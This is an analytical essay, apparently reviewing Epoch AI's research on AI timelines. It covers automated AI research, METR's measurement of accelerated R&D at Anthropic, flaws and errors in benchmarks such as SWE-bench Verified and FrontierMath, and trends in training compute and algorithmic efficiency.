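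The other check uses the whole industry. An H100 does about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so Nvidia's chips at the end of 2024 came to about 4 million H100-equivalents. The same growth rates give 16 to 25 million by June 2026. Dividing $175 billion by that range gives $7,000 to $11,000 per H100-equivalent, about what Erdil estimated. Both results can be right if his 2025 revenue estimate included substantial income from companies other than OpenAI and Anthropic. His claim that revenue per chip stays flat looks doubtful for the leading companies, but his broader point holds, because the average AI chip still does not earn many times what a person produces.

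### Doubts about a software-only singularity

Many short timelines assume that AI will automate AI research well before it automates other remote work. Better algorithms would then let the same chips run more and smarter AI researchers, who would find still better algorithms. A software-only singularity is a runaway speed-up of this kind, without matching growth in chips or data. If it happened, extrapolating from revenue would be useless, because AI's abilities would jump before revenue did.

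Erdil argued that runaway AI research is unlikely. A researcher's job is messy and includes much more than writing code and thinking about results, so it may be nearly as hard to automate as remote work in general. Research also requires experiments, which need computing power and data. A company that suddenly had a thousand times more research effort but the same chips would soon have far more ideas than it could test.

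His third reason concerns how researchers measure software progress. They usually assume that a better algorithm reduces the computing power needed by the same factor for models of every size. According to Erdil, who had worked on several such estimates, most of the important advances take large experiments to discover and work only in large models. If so, software progress would slow whenever computing power stopped growing. Epoch AI's essay on lead times makes a similar point, that slower growth in computing power could make it harder to run the experiments that lead to new algorithms.

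Erdil gave about a 10% chance that, within ten years, algorithmic progress would become ten times faster for at least a few months in a row while the stock of computing power no more than doubled. He thought a software-only singularity was about as likely as not if his arguments failed, so the 10% implies about a 20% chance that they fail. He called these arguments "not very strong", so giving them only about a 20% chance of failing is rather confident.

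He did think a broader economic explosion was plausible, in which AI first automates much of the economy and the extra output then pays for more chips, power stations and research. But an explosion that begins only after most work has been automated cannot make that automation happen much sooner.

### The strength of the compute limit

Erdil's second reason depends on how far extra thinking can replace extra experiments. Economists often describe such a relationship with a formula called constant elasticity of substitution. With equal weight on the two inputs, and everything measured relative to today, it gives

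speed of progress = (½ × computeᵖ + ½ × labourᵖ)^(1/p)

The exponent p measures how easily one input can replace the other. If p is negative, both are essential, and more labour alone can help only up to a point. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a reply to Epoch's argument about computing power, works through the case where p is −0.2. As labour grows without limit, the labour term approaches zero and the speed approaches (½)⁻⁵, or 32 times today's, which Forethought rounds to 30.

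Even a limit of that size allows the speed-up to which Erdil gave a 10% chance. In the formula above, progress is twice as fast with about 4.5 times as much research labour and ten times as fast with about 800 times as much. A large company could plausibly run that many AI researchers once they existed. But the limit is very sensitive to p. It is 1,000 when p is −0.1, 4 when p is −0.5, and 2 when p is −1.

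Some people with shorter timelines object that progress would surely slow down a lot if every AI researcher thought 50 times more slowly, so it is odd to think that making them 50 times faster would do little. One reply is that a shortage of either researchers or computing power can hold research back, and computing power would become scarce if researchers sped up. But then today's balance between the two would have to be close to the point where more labour stops helping, and there is no obvious reason why it should be.

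Critics also object that Erdil pictures AI workers as about as fast and clever as human ones. Companies can already pay more to make a model run faster. If speed is especially valuable in AI research, a company could buy a few very fast AI researchers long before it could afford to replace every remote worker. By the time AI had automated the whole economy, it might already far exceed human ability in a few important fields. Erdil's comparison with the total computing power of human brains does not rule this out, because AI researchers would need only a tiny part of that total.

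### Dividing research among a million AI workers

Epoch did not settle on Erdil's position. In November 2025 Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill wrote in Gradient Updates that both sides of the debate were relying on shakier data and assumptions than most people realised. They considered experiments the best way to make progress, according to *The future of AI*, Epoch's listing of its work on the subject. In June 2026 Ho and two colleagues proposed a way to track how far AI has automated AI research. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown think tank CSET, also concluded that the existing evidence was insufficient to measure or forecast this automation. It added that an extreme acceleration might be hard to detect in advance or to rule out.

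In Epoch's *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) argued that more researchers speed up progress only if someone can divide the work into different useful tasks and combine the results. Two identical factories produce twice as many goods as one, but two research teams that do the same work make the same discovery twice, and the second copy is nearly worthless.

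The standard economic models allow for diminishing returns, but they still assume that each doubling of the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion, however many there are already. If a doubling made progress 40% faster, ten doublings would make it 29 times faster and forty would make it about 700,000 times faster. Phil Trammell, Epoch's head of economics, found this implausible. He gave the example of doubling a robot factory's productivity. Engineers have to find, install and test improvements, usually over several rounds, so no number of today's engineers with today's tools could finish in ten minutes.

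He therefore proposed that the speed of research is limited by whichever is scarcer, research effort or what he calls parallelization technology, meaning the tools and methods that let many researchers work at once without getting in each other's way. If a company had a million AI researchers but could usefully coordinate only 10,000, adding another million would achieve nothing, while better coordination would help immediately.

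After full automation, the outcome depends on how fast these tools improve. If they improve at least as fast as the number of AI researchers grows, progress explodes as in the standard models. If they improve more slowly than that but faster than technology in general, the explosion still comes, but later. If they improve even more slowly, research may settle at a higher but steady rate of growth. Trammell accepted the usual evidence that algorithms have improved faster than the research effort behind them has grown. An explosion in his model also requires this, but he argued that it is not enough to predict one.

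Even with unlimited chips, a company could not try everything at once. If each parameter could take only two values, a model with 10 trillion parameters would still have 2 to the power of 10 trillion possible settings. Storing them all would need a structure too large for light to cross in the age of the universe. Experiments also take time, since each step of a training run can start only after the previous one finishes.

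Trammell gave several reasons why AI researchers might get round the limit. New copies of a model can share code, notes and results immediately, without years of training, so switching from human to AI researchers could bring one large jump in how many can work together. Each copy could also become more intelligent, and AI researchers would not leave to start rival companies. For now, though, the copies' similarity is a weakness. Trammell suggested that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

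He concluded that coordination problems might not prevent or even delay an explosion in AI research, but that forecasters had left them out of their models and hardly anyone had measured them. He proposed measuring them by giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as making a small language model train more efficiently, and seeing at what size the extra agents mostly repeat each other's work.

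### Measurements of AI speeding up research

For a long time, the best-known evidence of how much AI helps AI researchers was the researchers' own reports. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, the median estimate among heavy users on its staff was that AI had doubled their productivity, and the mean estimate was that it had more than tripled. A LessWrong post by wunan reproduced these figures along with a comment from Hjalmar Wijk, who suspected they were inflated. Todd reports that in a later survey of 18 Anthropic researchers, one thought a new model, Mythos Preview, could already replace an entry-level research scientist. Todd did not think AI's help to researchers was large enough to explain how good Mythos was.

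METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, reviewed how Anthropic had used such a survey in a risk report. METR (2026) concluded in May that the survey provided little evidence about overall risk. The sample was small, the questions were too coarse and poorly framed, and METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions.

Later in the year METR had access to much better data. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from August to October 2026, and held about fifteen interviews. They also studied internal figures on benchmark scores, training compute, staffing and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR accepted no payment from Anthropic apart from free use of its models. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks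 about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

The main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes the finding that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason. It tentatively estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, though other causes probably played a larger part in late 2025. If 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9 came from AI, AI alone had raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate.

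The doubling is less certain than that interval suggests. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. It falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Bot Mutiny reports that METR explained the lower figure by suggesting that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or that Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than other companies do. Most of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, and Erdil had warned that such tasks leave out much of a researcher's work.

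Staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model told METR that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double their estimate for an earlier model a few months before. In the formula with p at −0.2, 12 times as much research labour makes progress about three times as fast. Erdil's compute limit would therefore produce a large gap between personal productivity and the company's progress. Exaggerated self-reports would too, so it is unclear from these figures how much of the gap comes from a shortage of computing power.

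METR's finding does contradict Erdil's expectation that algorithmic progress would not accelerate substantially until AI had automated much of the economy. AI revenue is still a tiny fraction of the world's wages, yet AI already seems to have substantially accelerated progress at one leading company. Some people who follow AI research closely also expected too small a speed-up. thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, recalls that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves.) thezvi argues that events are now several months ahead of *AI 2027*, and that a naive extrapolation puts full self-improvement less than a year away.

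Erdil's 10% estimate is still untested. It concerned a tenfold acceleration while computing power no more than doubled, but Anthropic's spending on computing power has been growing about fourfold a year. A twofold acceleration there does not show what would happen if the company stopped adding chips. METR's statement that it saw no significant bottleneck to further progress is also compatible with Trammell's argument, which applies to far more AI researchers than any company can run today. People still direct the work at Anthropic and make the most important contributions to training new models.

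Anthropic had been more cautious in public than in private. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in August the company said AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the report, the company called a factor above two plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

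Outsiders cannot check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed with many of METR's conclusions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. According to thezvi, the removed material includes METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks, the part that would best test Erdil's and Trammell's arguments.

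## Doubts about what benchmark scores show

METR's estimate of how much Anthropic has accelerated is based mainly on benchmark scores, and Epoch has published many reasons to be careful with them. Epoch's researchers have criticised other people's benchmarks, found serious errors in their own, and built a board-game test on which the best models at first learned nothing. Anyone who doubts that AI is progressing rapidly can cite this work.

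A reviewer who writes that a coding test covers only simple repairs is describing the test, and will still be right if every model later gets full marks. Readers often mistake this kind of description for a forecast that models will struggle with the test for years, which events can prove wrong. Epoch's headlines have sometimes encouraged this mistake.

### Narrow tests with broad names

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problems from real software projects. A model receives a bug report and the project's code from before the bug was fixed, and has to write a fix. Automated tests then check that the bug is gone and that everything else still works. AI companies have often cited the score as evidence of how well their models do software engineering.

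*What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) found that the benchmark covers a small part of a software engineer's job. Human annotators had estimated that an experienced engineer would need less than 15 minutes for 39% of its 500 bug fixes, 15 minutes to an hour for another 52%, and more than four hours for only three of them. The benchmark hardly tests other parts of the job, such as designing systems and working out what a vague request means. All the problems come from twelve public projects, nearly half of them from the web framework Django. Half date from 2020 or earlier, so models have very probably been trained on the code, and perhaps on the fixes too.

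Brand and Denain did not expect models to do badly. They wrote that near-perfect scores would be strong evidence that AI could fix small and medium-sized bugs in Python projects without help, but they did not say when this might happen.

Passing the tests is also easier than satisfying a project's maintainers. A reader's comment on the blog of the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, cites a METR finding that maintainers would reject roughly half of the fixes that pass. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a 50% success rate on tasks of about 50 minutes when judged by the tests, but only on tasks of about 8 minutes when judged by the maintainers' standard.

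OSWorld, a test of how well AI uses a computer, has similar problems. It consists of 361 tasks on a Linux machine, such as filling the background of a picture with green, and the median task took a person about two minutes. Epoch AI checked every task for a review published in October 2025 and found that the test depends less on clicking through windows and menus than most people would assume. About 15% of the tasks need only typed commands, and in another 30% or so, a model can replace most of the clicking with a short program.

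Some instructions were also ambiguous. One asks for "the first textbox" on a slide to be aligned to the right, and the two reviewers disagreed about whether this clearly meant the text or the box. A model can lose the point there by making a reasonable guess, so failing the task is weak evidence about its skill with computers. The test's makers revised most of the instructions in July 2025 and another tenth of them in the following months, so some of the rise in scores may come from clearer tasks.

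The reviewers still thought that much of the rise, from under 10% to almost 70%, reflected real improvement. Scores have kept rising. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official results, lists 90.2% for the best system in August and 86% for Claude Fable 5, which had no separate channel for running code. The college students who took the original test scored 72%. The lab that made OSWorld has since released a harder version. According to Epoch AI's *OSWorld 2.0*, its tasks take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, nearly fifty times as long as the original tasks. Epoch was right that the original tasks were simple, but models also learned to do them within a year.

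### The software around the model

A language model by itself only produces text. To repair a program, it needs software, called a scaffold or harness, that opens files, runs its commands and returns the results. Brand and Denain collected examples of how much the scaffold affects scores on SWE-bench Verified. Claude 3.7 scored 62.3% with an ordinary scaffold and 70.2% with a custom one. GPT-4o went from 23% to 33.2% when testers changed the scaffold. A version of DeepSeek's R1 scored 33% in Epoch's setup, while DeepSeek reported 57.6% with a different scaffold.

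That last gap is almost 25 percentage points for a single model, while the best score on the benchmark rose by only about 9 points in 2025. A difference between the scores two companies announce may therefore come from their scaffolds rather than their models.

In a December 2025 essay, *Why benchmarking is hard*, Epoch AI wrote that the two largest influences on a score are the scaffold (the software around a model) and the company that runs the model for outside users. Scaffolds still affect scores on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games whose rules the player has to work out. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard scaffold and 99.9% with one that uses OpenAI's own features for managing a long history. OpenAI quoted the higher figure in its announcement.

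Both numbers are true. Customers also use a model through software, often its maker's, and a poor scaffold understates a model's ability. In September 2025, Epoch also found that developers had accurately reported recent models' scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. These questions need hardly any scaffold, which probably leaves less room for disagreement.

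### FrontierMath and the o3 announcement

Epoch designed FrontierMath to avoid the weaknesses of older mathematics tests, which models had nearly mastered and whose problems were often on the internet. More than 70 mathematicians contributed to it, according to *Thinking Machines* (2025). Its problems are original and mostly unpublished. A typical one takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days.

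A computer marks the answers, so each must be exact, such as a whole number or a formula. The model can write and run Python programs while it works, and under the conditions in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* it can use up to a million tokens. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* explains that the designers aimed for problems on which a guess would succeed less than 1% of the time. But the computer doesn't check the argument behind an answer. Anson Ho of Epoch later admitted that models can sometimes find the right answer by an informal argument that no mathematician would accept as a proof.

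When Epoch released the benchmark in November 2024, the best model solved about 2% of it. A month later OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had reached about 25%. When Epoch tested o3 after its release, the highest result was about 18.7%, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* (January 2026).

The test conditions explain at least part of the difference. OpenAI had published two scores each for o3 and the smaller o3-mini, one of 10% or less and one of 25% or more. A commenter from Epoch, replying to the LessWrong post *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, said o3-mini had scored 11% in Epoch's own test. The commenter did not know how OpenAI had obtained the higher scores. It might have used far more computing power, extra tools, or a majority vote, in which the model answers the same question many times and the most common answer counts. The public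 could not get that performance from the model. OpenAI could also see most of the problems it had commissioned, which made people more suspicious.

OpenAI's figure overstated what customers would get, but 18.7% was still nine times the previous record, so the dispute was not a reason to dismiss the result.

Progress was slower for most of 2025. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports that GPT-5 led in September with 24.83%. In October, Greg Burnham wrote a Gradient Updates essay called *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, a title that refers only to the models of that month. According to the summary in Epoch AI's *AI in math*, he had found that models had collectively solved 57% of the problems at least once. By the end of the year, the best score for a single model was 40.7%.

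### Errors in the answer key

In May 2026 Epoch AI reported in a notice in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. In June it corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12, a final total of 147, or 42%. Epoch had earlier estimated an error rate of 7% to 10%, according to Value the Markets' *Epoch AI Revises FrontierMath Benchmark After Identifying Errors*.

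The errors fixed in the FrontierMath audit had mostly lowered models' scores rather than inflated them, because a model that solves a problem correctly gets no point if the answer key is wrong. Epoch said that the corrections raised scores and left the order of the models much the same, according to backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*.

The effect may have been large on Tier 4, a set of 50 research-level problems that Epoch added in 2025. In May 2026 a system described in *AI co-mathematician* (2026) set a record by solving 23 of the 48 private problems, or 48%. Epoch's staff typed in the problems and collected the answers, so the developers never saw them. A month later Epoch corrected or removed 19 of the 50. If all 19 were among the 48 and the system could not have scored on any of them, it solved 23 of 29 valid problems, or 79%. This is an upper limit, because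 some of the faulty problems may have had usable answers.

Errors may also account for much of the ceiling that Burnham described. Models had together solved 57% of the problems by October 2025, and the audit later found nothing wrong with 58% of them. The match is partly luck, because the two groups of problems may differ, but a model is unlikely to match a reference answer that is wrong.

Epoch underestimated the errors in SWE-bench Verified too. Brand and Denain examined 40 of the problems that none of five leading systems had solved and judged 14 invalid. From this they estimated that 5% to 10% of the whole benchmark was faulty, a rate they called relatively low. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that its models often failed. The Decoder reported that at least 59.4% of these had tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark,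 not counting any errors among the other 362. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

Scores on the corrected FrontierMath rose quickly. Claude Fable 5 reached 88% on Tier 4 in June, according to *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a post on the blog of the marketing firm Digital Applied. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* claimed 98% for the model of that name, which corresponds to 40 of the 41 remaining private problems. The Chinese technology site QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) that Astra had also solved the last problem that no AI had solved before. It also reported that Epoch had declared the tier saturated, meaning that scores on it could no longer distinguish the best models.

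Epoch had described Tier 4 as a set of problems "with some potentially remaining unsolved by AI for decades". It completed the set on 30 June 2025, according to systems-analysis.ru, so the hardest problem lasted a little over 14 months. Epoch had hedged with "some" and "potentially", and a single unsolved problem would have been enough to vindicate it, but AI solved them all. Of all the expectations Epoch has attached to a benchmark, this one failed most clearly, because AI improved faster than the designers thought likely.

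In September, Epoch announced a successor, FrontierMath Erdős, which requires proofs. Its 68 problems were all unsolved as of August 2026 and are written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Grading therefore needs no answer key, and a model can't succeed by guessing an answer, though a mathematician can still make a mistake when translating a problem into Lean.

### A board game that models did not learn

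In July 2026 Epoch tried to measure whether AI improves with practice, as a new employee does. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) describes a test in which models repeatedly play Earthborne Rangers. Players explore a wilderness, build a deck of cards and pursue objectives. Epoch chose the game because it is obscure, so a model is unlikely to have memorised good strategies. It also consists almost entirely of text, so poor image recognition would not spoil the result. The part used in the test takes people two to four hours.

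Each model received the rulebook, a list of the cards and a map, and could write notes to itself. It was also told that only the last fifth of its playthroughs would count, so it could experiment in the others. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did not improve over 30 playthroughs, and all stayed far below the expert human score of 20 objectives out of 21.

Damage in Earthborne Rangers, called fatigue, removes cards from the player's deck, and the day ends when the deck is empty.

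| Player | Fatigue per round | Rounds in a day |
|---|---|---|
| Expert human | 0.6 | 15 |
| GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.1 | 7.7 |
| Random moves | 3.5 | 5.3 |

The two models pursued objectives without first dealing with threats, so they had about half as many rounds as the expert. They also experimented very little with their decks, though the best deck can score perhaps twice as much as the worst. Opus 4.8 tried only a quarter to a fifth as many decks as the older Opus 4.1. When Epoch gave the models an experienced player's advice, they gained just 2 to 3.5 objectives, although a more detailed guide later had a larger effect.

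The evidence was weaker than the headline implied. The expert score came from one experienced player, each model had only one to three full runs, and the software around the models was simple. The report mentions most of these weaknesses and says there might be a straightforward way to get the models to play better. It also suggests that AI companies could probably improve the scores by training on such games but had not made the effort. That is a much weaker claim than saying that AI cannot learn from practice.

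Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* reports that scores depended heavily on when the software replaces a model's long history with a summary. GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 percentage points higher with one setting than with another. Epoch also recruited 15 people to play the game under similar conditions, and 13 finished. It hired an outside auditor, Generality Labs, which admired the game but thought the arrangements for notes and summaries weakened it as a test of learning.

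Then, in September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which achieved a perfect score in over half its attempts by exploiting one very powerful card, according to *Benjamin Ou*, an Epoch AI page listing the work of one of the test's designers. Epoch banned the card, explaining that it let players skip most of the tactics the test was meant to measure. Its experiments with several other models suggested that the ban hardly affected their scores. But the best human player had used the same card, and one would hope that a player who learns would discover it. The ban is defensible as long as nobody cites the resulting lower scores as evidence of a failure to learn. Epoch now reports that leading models' average scores are above the human median and occasionally match the best person's.

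A model could still score high by playing well from the start, so Epoch measures learning separately by comparing a model's score after ten playthroughs with its score when it gets only two. At the time of the July audit, this difference was zero or negative. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 gained 5 objectives from the extra practice in one setting, and other leading models gained 2 or 3. These gains are modest out of 21 objectives, but the July headline was no longer true of the best models.

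### Whether Mythos was overhyped

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and limited access to selected partners because it considered the model dangerously good at attacking software. Sceptics thought the company was exaggerating. They pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar scores on several tests and that its release had not caused a disaster.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, a Gradient Updates article from June 2026, separates two skills that an attacker needs: finding a weakness in a program and writing an exploit, the code that uses the weakness to take control. For exploits, the article combines about fifteen benchmarks into a single score, using a variant of the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. Mythos Preview scored 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval of 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 scored 3 months ahead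 (interval of 1 to 5 months).

The sceptics' mistakes were understandable. Some had compared GPT-5.5 with results from an early internal version of Mythos, which was about as good as GPT-5.5. Others had relied on tests where both models were already close to the maximum score, so the results could not show how much better one of them was. The maximum can also be well below 100%. In a test called ExploitGym, only an estimated 60% to 70% of the weaknesses allow the kind of attack the test asks for, so the article counts 65% as a perfect score.

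There was less evidence about finding weaknesses. Serious vulnerabilities disclosed by 21 large organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. In June the same organisations disclosed about 1,500, more than three and a half times the monthly record before Mythos, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million of free use for this work, and older models might have found many of the same faults with the same funding. In curl, a heavily checked piece of software that other AI tools had already searched, Mythos found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms.

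The article concludes that Mythos was clearly a large advance in writing exploits, that its advantage in finding weaknesses on a fixed budget was uncertain, and that its abilities were not just "hype". The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) had also found that Mythos Preview could break into poorly defended systems, though no one was actively defending the institute's test networks. The article tempers half of Anthropic's claim, but its main result gives reason to expect faster progress than the sceptics expected.

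### What forecasters expected of 2025

The doubts would look better as forecasts if benchmark results had regularly disappointed people who expected rapid progress. Ho's January 2026 review, written with the AI Futures Project and AI Digest, tested this using predictions that 421 people had made in an AI Digest survey about a year earlier. Half of them expected that by 2030 machines could do every job better and more cheaply than people, so they were much more bullish than the public.

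| Benchmark | Best score around the start of 2025 | Median forecast for the end | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research (1 = human experts) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, computer security | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | about 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

The forecasters were nearly right about two of the benchmarks, too cautious about two and too optimistic about one. Their revenue forecast was even further off. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, but it reached $30.4 billion.

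SWE-bench Verified, the exception, puzzled Ho. He thought it unlikely that faulty problems had held scores down, because separate estimates, including the one by Brand and Denain, put the error rate at only 5% to 10%. OpenAI's audit a month later weakens that reasoning. If 16% of the problems reject correct repairs, a model that relies on skill alone cannot score much above 84%, which is close to where the best scores had stopped. At least one model had solved each of 87% of the problems, but a model that remembers the original repair from its training can pass a test that would reject an equally good one. If this explanation is right, the forecasts were too high more because of flaws in the benchmark than because forecasters overestimated the models' abilities.

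Epoch's own staff sometimes overestimated AI progress. In May 2025, Ho expected FrontierMath scores to be clearly above 50% by December and thought 75% was a reasonable forecast. He later blamed himself for reading too much into o3's sudden jump. His error weakens the argument that Epoch consistently plays AI down, and the Tier 4 forecast weakens the opposite argument.

Epoch's criticisms of what the tests measure have held up much better than expectations about how long models would fail them. Ho observed that RE-Bench, on which AI now beats the human baseline, consists of tidy tasks with quick feedback, very different from research involving millions of lines of code. *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, a February 2026 Epoch report, made a similar point about tests built from ordinary office work. Epoch expected progress on these tests to accompany real usefulness, but considered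 the tasks too self-contained for a high score to mean that AI could take over the whole job.

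## Findings that supported fast progress

Epoch has criticised individual benchmarks, but it also combines them into an index of AI progress, which by late 2025 was rising almost twice as fast as before 2024. Epoch has also measured how quickly companies increase their training compute and improve their methods. In 2023 it published a forecasting model with a median date of 2029 for transformative AI. These findings support a faster timeline than the two decades Erdil expected, though some are much less certain than others.

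### Growth in training compute

The growth rate of training compute is the best supported of these figures. Epoch AI checked its earlier estimate of fourfold growth a year against a larger database. It found that compute had recently grown four- to fivefold a year for each of notable models, frontier models, the largest language models and the largest models from leading companies. It recommended this rate as a starting point for forecasts, before adjusting for bottlenecks or speed-ups.

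Epoch AI estimates that the compute used for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of four- to sixfold. Its *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard last updated in November, still gives fivefold, or a doubling every 5.2 months. Over five years, compute would grow about 1,000-fold at a fourfold annual rate and 3,100-fold at a fivefold rate.

Two estimates in Epoch AI's data allow a rough check of the trend. GPT-4, released in March 2023, used about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and Grok 4, released in July 2025, used about 5 × 10²⁶. That is a 24-fold increase in 2.3 years, or 3.9-fold a year. But Epoch's 90% interval for GPT-4 runs from 8 × 10²⁴ to 4.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and this uncertainty alone means the growth rate could be anywhere from 2.8-fold to 5.9-fold a year. The trend is more reliable than a comparison of any two models because it draws on many of them.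 Epoch AI's estimate of the slope hardly changed when it used the top 5, 10 or 15 models, or started the series in a different year.

### How fast software improves

Companies also learn to get the same result from less compute. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) used data on 231 models released between 2012 and 2023 to estimate how fast this happens. All the models had been scored on how well they predict text from Wikipedia or from an older collection called Penn Treebank.

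Newer models are usually larger as well as better designed. To separate the effect of design from that of size, the researchers took the standard formula for a model's avoidable error, A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ, and assumed that each year of better methods is equivalent to multiplying the parameters N and the tokens D by fixed amounts. They estimated those amounts by fitting the formula to the data. Since compute is about 6ND, multiplying the two amounts gives the yearly reduction in the compute needed.

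They found that the compute needed for a given result had halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. To convert this into a yearly factor:

2^(12 ÷ 8.4) ≈ 2.7

The interval runs from 1.8-fold to 6.3-fold a year. Even the low end is faster than Moore's law, under which chips double in power every two years, a rate of 1.4-fold a year. But by the paper's estimate, larger models and datasets account for 60 to 95% of the improvement in performance, and better algorithms for only 5 to 40%.

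In December 2025 the central estimate more than doubled. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, used scores on many benchmarks instead of errors in predicting text. They wrote a model's capability as

capability = k × ln(compute) + b

where k shows how much extra compute helps and b stands for the quality of the methods. Meta's Llama models gave them a way to find k, because Meta had trained several sizes of each generation by the same recipe, so that compute was the main difference between them. Whatever part of the frontier's rise compute could not explain, they credited to software.

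| Models used to measure k | k | Software progress per year (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 5-fold (2 to 10) |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 4-fold (1 to 10) |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 20-fold (7 to 50) |

With the average k of 0.168 and a yearly rise in b of 0.297, the central estimate of software progress is e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about sixfold a year. The overall range is 1 to 50, where 1 means no improvement. The estimate of k comes from only twelve models, four in each family. The researchers distrusted the Llama 3.1 result but kept it because they had no strong reason to exclude it. Without it, the estimate would be four- or fivefold, which is within the 2024 interval.

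"Sixfold a year" is a poor summary of Epoch AI's findings. In the same month, Epoch's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) reported that models become about three times cheaper to develop each year.

### Multiplying compute by software

Forecasters often multiply the two trends and call the result "effective compute", the compute a company would need if methods had never improved. Here is the calculation with training compute growing fivefold a year.

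| Software progress per year | Effective compute per year | After three years |
|---|---|---|
| 1-fold (bottom of the 2025 range) | 5-fold | 125-fold |
| 2.7-fold (2024 estimate) | 13-fold | 2,400-fold |
| 6-fold (2025 estimate) | 30-fold | 27,000-fold |
| 50-fold (top of the 2025 range) | 250-fold | 16 million-fold |

Epoch's two central estimates give three-year totals that differ by a factor of eleven. In their 2024 paper, Ho and colleagues also multiplied hardware growth by software savings, for 2014 to 2023. Physical compute had grown about a million-fold and software had reduced the compute needed by a factor of 22,000, so effective compute had grown 22-billion-fold. They warned against taking this literally, because they had not seen a software saving of even 10,000-fold anywhere in their data.

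Their main worry was that many improvements only help large models. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates that with 10¹⁶ FLOP of training compute, tiny by modern standards, software progress over a decade could be as little as 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain from Moore's law. At 2023 levels of training compute, switching from an older design called the LSTM to the transformer, on which nearly all language models now rely, was enough to reduce the compute needed by a factor of 352. The 2024 paper had estimated the transformer's advantage over older designs at only about sevenfold, with an interval of 3 to 46. If efficiency gains depend this much on scale, software progress is partly a result of growing compute, and a forecaster can't extend the software trend while assuming that compute stays constant.

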